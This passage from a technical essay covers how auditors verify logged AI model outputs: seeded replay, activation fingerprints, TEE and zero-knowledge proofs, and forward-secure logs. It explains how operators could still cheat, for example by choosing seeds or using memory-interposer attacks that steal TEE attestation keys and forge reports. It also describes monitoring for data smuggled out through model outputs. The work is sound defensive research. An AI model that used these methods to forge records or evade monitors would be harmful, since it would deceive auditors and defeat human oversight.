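Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model has reached the number in its answer about paracetamol. With invented figures, the two leading tokens might look like this:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The model would pick 4 about 87 percent of the time if these were the only two tokens, but with this seed it picks 8. The unaltered record scores 0, and a record in which someone has changed the 8 to a 4 scores 1.0. Rounding can't explain a gap that large if it typically shifts the totals by a few hundredths.

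The auditor feeds the question and the logged answer into the model together and gets the logits for every position in a single pass. At each position, she checks whether the logged token is the one the device should have picked, given the logged text before it. If the model wrote a fresh answer instead, one different token early on would change everything after it. Processing text this way often has three to five times the throughput of generating it.

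### Why exact equality fails

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get either 100 or 101 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the second addition gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different answers.

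Software can remove much of this variation if the verifier uses the same hardware and the same program as the device. The auditor could then demand an exact match. But her laptop probably has a different chip from the device on the counter, so she needs a tolerance.

To set the threshold, she runs the agreed model on hardware she trusts, scores the resulting tokens, and averages the scores over each batch. She then picks a value that these honest batches rarely exceed. Karvonen and colleagues did this for three open models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest runs.

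They then deliberately made the model deviate, for example through 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. Token-DiFR separated these outputs from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect separation). On the two smaller models, it needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits.

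So many tokens are needed because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and with minor deviations over 95 percent of tokens still matched. The pharmacy's five answers might come to 200 tokens, which could be too few to reveal quantisation. Averaging can also hide a small edit. A changed dose affects one token, and in a 300-token answer a score of 1.0 raises the average by only about 0.003. An auditor looking for edited answers should also check the largest scores.

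The tolerance also depends on which setups count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of Nvidia chip, the wider tolerance hid a small temperature change in the largest model, at least when they used the simple average. With another popular software package, honest runs of that model differed from the reference about as much as runs with the compressed memory, so they left that package out of the main comparison. Either decision is defensible, but the auditor should make it before she sees the log. A pharmacy that could choose the reference setups could widen the tolerance until its cheaper model passed.

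### What the pharmacy can still choose

Replay catches a pharmacy that edits the text, but not one that reruns the model. The pharmacy can try new seeds until the model answers "4 grams", which would take one or two attempts in the example, and then have the device sign a record with that seed. Every token in the record scores 0 because the named model does give this answer with this seed, even though the customer received a different answer.

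One remedy is to take the choice of seed away from the pharmacy. The device could compute it as

seed = H(K || record number || question)

where K is a secret value whose hash the auditor received before the first question. The pharmacy can't change K later without contradicting that hash, so each question at each position has one seed. It could still reword the question until the answer changed, and replay would not reveal that either, since the auditor has only the log's version of what the customer asked. A checkpoint that someone else kept from that morning closes both routes for changes made afterwards. The two checks work well together: the checkpoint dates the record, and replay ties its text to the model.

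### Fingerprints of the computation

Some methods compare the model's internal numbers instead of the chosen tokens. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the activations, the values that the model computes on the way to an answer. The provider keeps only the largest values from the last layer, which rounding disturbs least, and encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing all the last layer's values would take 262 kilobytes. A verifier reruns the model on the text, finds the largest values again and checks that they are close to the encoded ones.

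In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold for all models was too coarse to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their fingerprint, which compresses the activations with a random projection, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation.

Both fingerprints have a more basic limit. The pharmacy can write "the maximum is 4 grams" by hand, run the genuine model over that sentence and save the activations. The fingerprint will match perfectly, because it only shows that the model processed the text, not that it generated it. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation. Fingerprints are still useful against a provider that wants to save money by using a cheaper model, since producing valid ones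 requires running the expensive model anyway, but they do little to stop an operator from logging a false answer. Scoring tokens with the seed is the better check for that, as long as the operator couldn't choose the seed.

### A verification server

An AI company can also use replay to monitor its own machines. Its gateway logs every input, output and seed, and a trusted logging device signs hashes of these records with a key that no other machine holds. An isolated verification server then reruns a random sample. This is meant to detect an intruder who controls the servers that run the model and could send out stolen data, such as the weights, through the model's answers.

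The company can limit the leak without knowing how the intruder would encode the data. A position where the verification server would accept only one token can carry no hidden information, and a position where it would accept two can carry at most one bit. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, a detector based on token scores cut the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly rating fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. At that rate, up to about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers could contain at least one false alarm.

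The arrangement rests on five assumptions:

- The verification server runs its code correctly.
- The log contains every message, exactly as the company sent it, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which records the server will sample.
- The verification server is not itself a way to get data out.
- The intruder can't choose or bias the random numbers.

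The second is the completeness problem again, and the fifth is the pharmacy's trick with the seeds. The company owns all of the machines. That is fine when the suspect is an intruder, but a regulator who suspects the company would be relying on the company to check itself.

### How many records to rerun

Rerunning every record in a large log takes a lot of compute, so the auditor picks records at random after the operator has committed to the log. Her chance of picking at least one false entry is P = 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for random checks of a data centre's traffic, but here p is the share of false entries and n is the number she audits. If 1 percent of entries are false and she audits 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The check covers only outputs that were logged.

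Picking a false entry also isn't the same as recognising it. If replay exposes a fraction d of the false entries it is given, p in the formula becomes p × d:

| False entries in the log | Share that replay exposes | Entries audited | Chance of exposing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | Half | 300 | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | All | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

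The third row applies to the pharmacy if it answers thousands of questions and falsifies one answer. Random auditing is good at catching repeated falsification but poor at catching a single false answer. An auditor who already suspects the answer about paracetamol should replay that record instead of sampling at random.

If replay wrongly flags 1 percent of honest entries, an entirely honest log would produce at least one false alarm in 95 percent of audits of 300 entries. A single alarm would therefore be almost no evidence of cheating. The auditor needs a false-alarm rate well below the rate of cheating she hopes to find, or she has to look for more alarms than honest entries would produce.

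### When the verifier can't have the weights

Everything so far assumes that the auditor has a copy of the model. Many companies keep their weights secret, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't use their methods on such models. Three alternatives let the company do the recomputation and give the auditor evidence that it did so correctly.

The last row of the table comes from *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The company publishes a hash of its full-precision model. While it serves customers, it saves the logits behind each choice, about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, and sends a hash of them with the answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer. After receiving an answer, she reveals that she is the auditor and demands a proof of how far the saved logits are from those of the full-precision model. Ordinary rounding leaves almost all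 of these distances small, while a cheaper model produces many large ones.

On a single request, the test detected a smaller substitute model in 42 to 99 percent of cases. It detected reduced precision in only 1.3 to 10.3 percent, so the auditor needs thousands of requests. Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 triggers an alarm, but they tested only a few thousand requests and extrapolated the rate using a statistical model of rare events.

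Saving the logits reduces the server's throughput by at most 1 percent, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. The total overhead is low because the method assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10 percent of requests, so checking a small sample is enough. That assumption is reasonable for a company that cheats to cut costs, but not for a pharmacy that wants to hide one answer. The prototype computed the proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, a TEE on an ordinary processor, so it avoids only the need for a TEE on the GPU, although Guo and colleagues describe the method as working without trusted hardware.

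*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that openly relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). AFTune divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. For each request, the company stores the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. Later the customer picks a block, and a TEE on the company's premises loads only that block. The TEE checks the stored activations against the hashes, recomputes the block and compares the results. The weights never leave the company, and no single TEE has to hold the whole model. The customer has to trust the hardware maker and the chain of keys behind the TEE's report.

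For two language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, AFTune added 4 to 15 percent to the response time and about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage per request. Checking took 6 to 27 seconds. These requests took only about a third of a second, so long answers would presumably need more time and storage. With bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that many models use, the tolerance had to allow for rounding errors so large that a deliberate change to the activations could alter the answer and still pass. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit precision as the minimum for checking answers. Their default setup used bfloat16, so a secure version may be slower than the published figures.

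A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result. It needs no trusted hardware and can keep some of the inputs, such as the weights, secret. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, then a leading system, would need about 23 days of preparation for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) now proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 a minute for Google's Gemma 3. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Verifying a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

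| Method | Who runs the model again | Extra cost for every answer | Cost of checking one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | The verifier | None beyond logging | One pass over the text |
| Random auditing (Guo and colleagues) | The company, in a TEE in the prototype | Up to 1% of throughput | 400 to 900 times the original computing time |
| Recomputing blocks (Jin and colleagues) | The company, in a TEE | 4–15% more response time | 6 to 27 seconds for one block |
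| Zero-knowledge proof (Gailly and colleagues) | The company | None if it proves only audited answers | Just over a minute for 100 tokens of Gemma 3, plus seconds to verify |

At these speeds, a pharmacy running Gemma 3 could reasonably generate a proof for any answer an auditor questioned. For the largest commercial models, recomputation in a TEE looks more practical for now. Like replay, even a perfect proof shows only that the model gives this output for this input. It can't show that a customer ever asked the question.

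### Who can hold the weights and still be independent

If the pharmacy uses an open-weight model, anyone can be the verifier. The auditor downloads the weights from their publisher, checks their hash against the one in the log, and needs only the records from the pharmacy. Hardware may be the harder part, because a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which the client sends the work to two servers and checks the result with data published by the model's owner. For a model of that size, this takes 179 megabytes of local storage. Neither server learns the question, which matters for medical queries. The protocol assumes that the two servers don't collude, so the pharmacy must not control both.

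If the firm that built the device owns the weights, it could do the replay. It is separate from the pharmacy, but unlike the chip maker, it isn't neutral. A dangerous answer damages its reputation, so it would gain from reporting that the model could never have produced "8 grams" and that the pharmacy must have typed it. To keep the firm from deciding the result, the auditor could have it load the weights into a TEE that runs her replay program and outputs the scores.

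An AI company that runs its own secret model is least able to vouch for itself, because it operates the model and no one else has the weights. It can give an inspector a copy of the weights under strict confidentiality, as in the proposed secure facility for data-centre inspections, or use one of the three methods above.

In every case, an outsider must have the hash of the weights before the disputed answers are generated. Otherwise the pharmacy could retrain an open model until it reliably answered "4 grams", rewrite the log to name the retrained version, and give the auditor weights that reproduce every record.

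## How device keys fail

Replaying the model can show that "8 grams" is its answer, but the auditor relies on keys to connect the record to the device on the counter. Two of her six premises concern those keys: only this device holds the private key, and it signs only what the named software produced. Leaving aside broken algorithms, these premises depend on five more specific assumptions about the hardware:

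- Nobody can guess the key.
- The manufacturer left no usable copy of the key outside the secure hardware.
- Nobody can read the key out of that hardware.
- The hardware signs only accurate reports about the software it runs.
- The report describes the machine that does the work.

The damage also depends on which key is stolen. A thief who has the device key can write records under the device's established name. A thief who has only the attestation key can't do that, but can make a new key pair on a laptop and forge a report that a genuine TEE holds it. In a careful design, every restart brings a new device key and a new report, so the pharmacy could explain the forged key by claiming that the device restarted on the morning in question.

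### Guessed and copied keys

A faulty random number instruction on some AMD Zen 5 processors could let an attacker guess a signing key. The auditor would not notice, because a signature made with a guessed key is as valid as one made by the device.

Android phones show how copies of a key leak. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install an attestation key from Google during manufacture. The phone uses this key to sign certificates about its hardware and software. Many phones deliberately share a key, because a key unique to one phone would let apps track its owner.

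A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how such keys leak. Many makers deliver the key in a file that only the intended phone's secure hardware can decrypt, so a copy is useless on other devices. But the development tools also accept unencrypted keys for testing. If a maker or supplier uses that test mode on phones for sale, anyone who gets the file can load the key into other devices. Google forbids shipping phones this way, but it can't fully automate checking for it and relies partly on makers' assurances and on audits.

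The owner of a modified phone can use a leaked key to make it pass as an unmodified one. The forger needs no access to the phone the key came from, because people trade the key files. Community reports, which A-SIT Plus treats as anecdotal, suggest that a traded key typically works for a few days to two weeks before Google revokes it. A-SIT Plus also argues that leaked keys are poorly suited to mass fraud and matter most where the attacker controls the device. An operator who wants to forge a log always has that control.

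Even without a leak, a shared key shows only that some phone from the batch signed the report. To check a log on one phone, an auditor needs a separate device key that she has linked to that phone.

Google responded by removing private attestation keys from the factory. Under the newer scheme, the factory handles only public keys, and the phone later receives short-lived certificates over the internet. Google (2022) planned to require this from Android 13, but A-SIT Plus dates the requirement to Android 15, so many phones in use may still have older keys. Most of these keys are not necessarily suspect, since a key stored in a properly encrypted file is about as safe as one loaded directly into the chip.

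The keys that sign software leak too. *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection* (2026) found 252 preinstalled apps signed with 13 compromised keys, on devices from seven manufacturers. These are developers' keys, not device keys, but someone who has one can give a malicious app an authentic signature. If a logging app were signed with such a key, a forger could replace the app without compromising the device key.

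### Keys read out of server processors

A language model needs far more memory than a processor contains, so a server's TEE keeps its data encrypted in ordinary memory modules. In 2025, researchers showed twice that an interposer, a small board placed between the processor and these modules, can be used to observe the traffic between them and recover signing keys from it.

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. If K is the processor's secret key, a the address in memory and m the data, the module receives

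c = E_K(a, m)

and the same data at the same address always gives the same c. An observer can't decrypt c but can recognise when a value comes back, and for some programs, such repetitions reveal a private key. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server design protects up to a terabyte, and large models don't fit within the old limit.

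WireTap, the first of the two attacks, targeted SGX, Intel's TEE for single programs, on servers with older DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer can be built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, and the attacker needs physical access to the server. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the machine's attestation key took less than 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the researchers then forged SGX reports that passed Intel's own verification software, joined the test version of a blockchain network and received the secret its members share.

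A month later, in *TEE.fail*, an overlapping team (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to TDX, the Intel TEE that isolates whole virtual machines. They again needed less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of observing memory at about $170,000. They say a hobbyist with tweezers and a simple soldering iron could build the equipment. The attacker must also control the operating system. The essay gives the time as about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives it as three minutes, perhaps because the figures cover different steps.

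Intel certifies a provisioning key for each processor, and this key certifies the quoting enclave's attestation key. Chuang and colleagues took a provisioning key and used it to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. To demonstrate this, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

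The extracted key came from a machine whose status was "UpToDate", the status a careful verifier demands. Requiring current firmware protects the auditor from Fabricked, the software attack on AMD's start-up process, but not from this attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors. SGX's replacement, TDX, has the same problem.

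A thief can also skip attestation and take the device key. On an AMD server with Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. On an Intel server, they took a blockchain program's private key from its enclave without using the stolen provisioning key. If the pharmacy's on-device signer ran in such a virtual machine, the pharmacy could copy the device key to a laptop and sign a record saying "4 grams". The device's attestation reports would still be genuine, and they would accurately show the auditor the approved software running on the approved machine.

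### Forged reports without a stolen key

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in September, that breaks the isolation around the key. It uses an interposer, a board that drops chosen writes to memory. Server TEEs encrypt memory but don't check whether its contents are current, so the processor reads the old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per interposer when bought for ten, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one brief visit to the machine to install the board.

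On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine with software they chose and changed its recorded measurement to that of a trusted program. When the machine requested an attestation report, Intel's firmware produced a valid one with the false measurement, so the forger did not need the attestation key. As with Fabricked, the pharmacy could run a cheap model while reporting the tested model's measurement.

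DDRop may also expose device keys, depending on the key and how the server is set up. The published demonstrations do not include extracting Intel's attestation keys. In TDX's default mode, however, the researchers could switch another virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore it, without changing its attestation status. The copy would include any device key stored in that memory. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents this, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). That mode does not prevent the forged measurement. DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP.

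A forger who has extracted a key with TEE.fail can remove the interposer and go on forging from anywhere, so an inspection that finds no interposer doesn't show that reports made after the theft are genuine. DDRop requires the interposer to be in place while the forger falsifies the measurement, so an unannounced inspection might find it. Slow memory is a less reliable clue, because DDRop runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow it down.

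Some attacks of this kind need no physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one from the research project that also produced Fabricked. The attack uses only software the host controls and has the same results as Fabricked, including forged attestation reports.

The last assumption, that the report describes the machine doing the work, failed in the demonstration closest to an AI service. Chuang and colleagues used dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, to host a chat interface for a language model. They forged the processor's report and presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. The service passed both checks while running without any TEE protection. They did not have to extract a key from the Nvidia chip because, with the processor's report forged, nothing connected the genuine GPU report to the machine that was answering.

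| Assumption that breaks | Case | Access needed | What the attacker can then forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can guess the key | Poor random numbers on some Zen 5 processors | None | Possibly any signature by a key made from them |
| No usable copy outside the hardware | Leaked Android attestation keys | A copied key file | Reports that a modified phone is unmodified |
| Nobody can read the key out | WireTap | The server, for under 45 minutes | SGX reports |
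| Nobody can read the key out | TEE.fail | The server, for 3 to 15 minutes, and its operating system | SGX and TDX reports, and records under keys taken from virtual machines |
| Only accurate reports | DDRop | One brief visit and the host's software | TDX reports with another program's measurement |
| Only accurate reports | Mior | The host's software | SEV-SNP reports |
| The report describes this machine | Borrowed Nvidia attestation in TEE.fail | A forged processor report and a genuine GPU elsewhere | Evidence that an unprotected AI service runs on protected hardware |

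### The operator has the machine

The chip makers do not regard the interposer attacks as exposing defects they should fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel decided not to list WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and points to a 2021 paper in which it had already stated the limits of its memory encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Both companies also put DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

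This is a reasonable position for the product they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company wants protection from other customers, intruders and administrators working remotely. It can leave physical security to the cloud company, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. The Ritual engineer calls an interposer attack in such a building "loud". Someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a running server and collect the data, and several people may notice. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google and goes further. She thinks it is a mistake to use confidential computing to avoid having to trust the host, and that its value lies in making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive.

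When a log is meant to check its operator, the potential attacker is the operator. Suppose the pharmacy's model runs in a TDX virtual machine on a server in the back room. The pharmacy owns the server, has the administrator's password and controls who enters the room. It therefore already has the physical access and control of the operating system that a stranger would struggle to get for a TEE.fail attack. It needs only the equipment, some skill and a quarter of an hour. After an overdose, the attack could cost far less than the claim for damages.

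The chip makers assume that the operator can be trusted with physical access to the machine, but the auditor uses the chip because she doesn't trust the operator. If she takes "hardware-protected key" to mean that the key is protected from the pharmacy, she is assuming something neither company promised. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks, many of which let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. Intel leaves this to the reader of the report, who "should understand the physical protection properties" of the machine.

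The problem also arises in proposals to enforce AI rules through chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assumes the adversary has the device in hand, and argues against treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. It sorts adversaries into three tiers. Some would realistically attack mostly through software, such as weak firmware or flawed licence checks. More capable ones could realistically attack selected machines physically, but not on an industrial scale. The paper cites a RAND report's finding that existing GPU security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

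To hide a large training run, a country would have to tamper with thousands of chips, which is reassuring for a treaty on computing power, but forging a log requires tampering with only one. The pharmacy has a single server, and even an AI company with 100,000 GPUs could use one extracted key to produce false reports for many supposed machines, unless the verifier checks which processor each report names.

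Most operators will probably never attempt this. Forging a record signed by a hardware key is still much harder than editing a file or copying a key from a disk, and an operator who has bought an interposer will find it difficult to call the result an accident. These are good reasons to use the hardware in ordinary audits. They are weaker reasons to rely on it when one record decides a large claim, because the operator who most needs a forgery is also the one most willing to pay for it.

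### Location checks and lists of known machines

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check where a machine is. The owner of a data centre vouches for the machines in its building, as in *TEE Anchor*, so a key extracted from a server in someone's basement is no longer useful. Intel has published a standard form for this, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner signs an identifier that appears in the processor's reports.

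Cloud companies differ in how they vouch for the machines they run. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a report from an ordinary TDX virtual machine at Google carried no signature from Google about its location. The engineer could run Google's published firmware on a private machine and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure did provide an endorsement, but the underlying hardware report measured a layer of Microsoft's own software, and outsiders couldn't confirm that the running version matched the published source. Amazon's Nitro signs the software's measurement and the operator's identity together, which makes verification simple but also makes Amazon the trust root for everything. When the essay was written, Google was working on linking the processor's identity to its own infrastructure, and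 Intel had not shipped the tools for its endorsement.

A location check relies on the building's owner being independent of the operator. This is plausible if the pharmacy rents a server from a cloud company. But if a large AI company runs its model in its own data centre, its endorsement gives no protection against the company itself. Google's certificates for its own AI chips have the same limitation.

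It also assumes that the building keeps attackers out, including people who work there. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three other ways to get an interposer in: an insider with access to the racks, tampering with modules during delivery, and access that a government compels. The essay points out that a government might not need to send anyone. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The essay also suggests, without proof, that Intel and AMD may keep the root secrets of the processors they sell and could be forced to hand over keys. These are mostly threats to secrecy, so an auditor can usually ignore them when the worry is that a pharmacy falsified a dose, but not when auditing a government's own AI system.

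Physical security can't stop an attack that runs in software. A host that uses Mior can forge reports from a server in a well-protected building, and the location check will still be correct. The auditor still has to trust the host's administrators or establish that the servers don't have the flaws such attacks exploit.

A stricter verifier accepts reports only from individual processors that she has listed in advance, so a key extracted from any other processor is useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing processors in places known to be physically secure, and that physical security is essential. If the auditor lists the processor in the pharmacy's back room, the pharmacy can't substitute a second server, but it can still extract the listed processor's key and use it to make reports that carry the right identifier.

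### Enclosures and keys held elsewhere

If the machine has to stay with the operator, the auditor can try to make tampering visible or destructive. A tamper-evident case shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the opening and responds, for example by erasing its keys. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD recommends such measures for some of its products. In September 2026, after a researcher read protected data from an older programmable chip through its back, the company said this kind of access was outside its threat model and advised customers with high-risk uses to consider tamper-responsive enclosures, coatings or potting (casting the parts in resin).

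AMD has since announced chips with a second layer of silicon bonded to the back, which contains sensors and prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with the layer or removes it. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are specialised chips for uses such as defence and industry, not server processors. A shield on the back of a chip also wouldn't protect a memory module in a separate slot, which is where WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop attach. To block those attacks, an enclosure has to cover the processor, the memory and the connections between them.

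A seal works only if someone independent applied it, recorded what it looked like and comes back to inspect it. The pharmacy must also be unable to open the case and reseal it undetected between visits. Repairs complicate this, because an honest operator has a reason to break the seal when a memory module fails. The auditor can limit the damage by treating a broken seal as the end of one log and being present when a new key is enrolled.

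A simpler precaution is to keep the device key out of ordinary memory. A TPM, or a small chip with a counter like the one by Levin and colleagues, signs internally, so an interposer on the server's memory can't read the key while it is in use. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several physical weaknesses of small chips, including faults induced with voltage or lasers, direct probing and side-channel leaks. And if the pharmacy can falsify the TEE's measurement, it can have the small chip sign answers from the wrong model.

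The operator can also give up control of the key. *Attestable Audit* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem, in which a developer wants to prove properties of secret software without revealing it. Its protocol works in principle on anyone's TEE, but because of TEE.fail, the paper recommends a host with no reason to attack either side. A developer who ran the machine could forge certificates, and a malicious host could copy the secret software. The paper suggests cloud providers as natural candidates, partly because they often keep even the locations of their data centres secret.

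For the pharmacy, this could mean a signing service run by another party. The device would send the service a hash of each record as it produced it, and the service would sign the hash and refuse to sign a second one for the same position in the log. The pharmacy could take its own server apart without finding the key. But like a signing chip, the service would also sign false answers. The log would also stop whenever the network connection failed, unless the device stored records to be signed later, which would give the pharmacy time to change them.

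Verifying the answer as well as the signature requires running the model outside the pharmacy's control. The Ritual engineer notes that results become more trustworthy as more independent hosts run the same computation, because one honest host is enough to expose a difference. But secrecy gets worse, because each host that holds the data is another place it can leak from. The pharmacy could send each question to two companies and compare the answers, using a shared seed and a tolerance for rounding. Neither company would gain from changing 8 grams to 4, but both would see what customers ask about their medicines.

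## What a log still proves after its key is stolen

The date in a log record is just another field, so a thief who has the device key can sign a record with any date. Suppose the pharmacy's device answered 8 grams on day 20 of its log, and someone copied the device key on day 40. On day 85 the thief writes a second version of the log, in which the answer on day 20 is 4 grams, and signs every record in it. Using a stolen key to sign records dated before the theft is called backdating. The signatures in both versions pass a check against the device's real public key, and nothing in either file shows which version came first.

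The theft therefore casts doubt on records that the thief never touched. The auditor can't use the signatures to tell the genuine entries of the first 39 days from later forgeries. To verify those entries, she needs evidence that the thief can't forge with the stolen key.

### Revocation lists and the date of the theft

The authority that certified a stolen key normally revokes it by adding its certificate to a signed list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. Careful verifiers then stop relying on new signatures, but the auditor must still decide which old ones to accept. If she no longer treats any record signed with the key as authentic, as AIREP does, she loses 39 days of good evidence. She could instead accept records dated before the revocation, but then she would also accept every backdated forgery.

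The date on the list can also mislead her. If the pharmacy notices the theft on day 90, the revocation date is day 90 at the earliest, although the key has been unsafe since day 40. RFC 5280, the internet standard for these lists, has an optional field for the earlier date. A passage quoted in the software company Devart's documentation defines this "invalidity date" as the date on which the key is known or suspected to have become unsafe, which may precede the revocation date. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* says certification authorities should instead move the revocation date itself back if they learn that the theft happened earlier. Mozilla acknowledges that this departs from the practice RFC 5280 recommends, but it helps any verifier that reads only the revocation date.

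The operator often supplies the earlier date. A dishonest pharmacy could publish its own key anonymously, claim that a burglar stole it and disown the record with 8 grams. It could also report a real theft but claim that it happened before a record it wants to disown.

In *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) mention a way to limit such claims. The parties agree in advance how long a signer has to report a theft, and they don't treat a signature as final until that period has passed. If the pharmacy has 30 days, a record signed on day 45 becomes final on day 75, and the pharmacy can't disown it on day 90. This also applies to a record the thief signed, if the pharmacy doesn't report the theft in time.

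### Erasing old keys

Forward security is the property that stealing today's key does not allow a thief to forge yesterday's records. A device can achieve it by changing its key constantly and destroying each old one. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described such a design in 1998. The logging machine shares a secret starting key A_0 with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, it computes three values for each entry m_j:

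Y_j = H(Y_{j-1} || m_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

Y_j is the usual hash chain, and Z_j is an HMAC or a similar code made with the secret key A_j. The machine overwrites A_j as soon as it has computed A_{j+1}.

A thief who breaks in after the pharmacy's third answer finds A_4. To change the third answer, the thief would need to reverse the hash function to get A_3. The thief can delete the third record but can't fill the gap. Ending the log early doesn't work either, because a properly closed log has a final record made with the key for that position, and the machine then destroys the key. Bellare and Yee's 1997 scheme for the same problem changes the key at the end of each time period instead, so a thief can still forge entries from the current period.

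To check entry j, the trusted machine starts from A_0 and recomputes every key up to A_j. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts this as a practical drawback, because the work grows with the log. It hardly matters for the pharmacy, since a laptop can compute a million hashes in about a second. A bigger problem is that anyone who holds A_0 can also forge the log, so the auditor's check won't settle a dispute with the pharmacy.

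Forward-secure signatures remove that problem. Anderson proposed them in 1997, and Bellare and Miner formalised them in 1999. The public key stays the same for the life of the log, while the private key changes every period. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) likewise separated creating a forward-secure log from verifying it, so that outsiders could check it.

A simple version needs only ordinary signatures and a Merkle tree. The device makes 365 key pairs, one for each day, and the auditor keeps the root of a tree over the public keys. Each night the device erases that day's private key. Someone who breaks in on day 40 gets the private keys for days 40 to 365 but none of the earlier ones. Proving that a day's public key is in the tree takes at most nine hashes, or 288 bytes.

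Key evolution does not protect entries written after the theft, because the thief can compute every later key with the same formula the device uses. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control.

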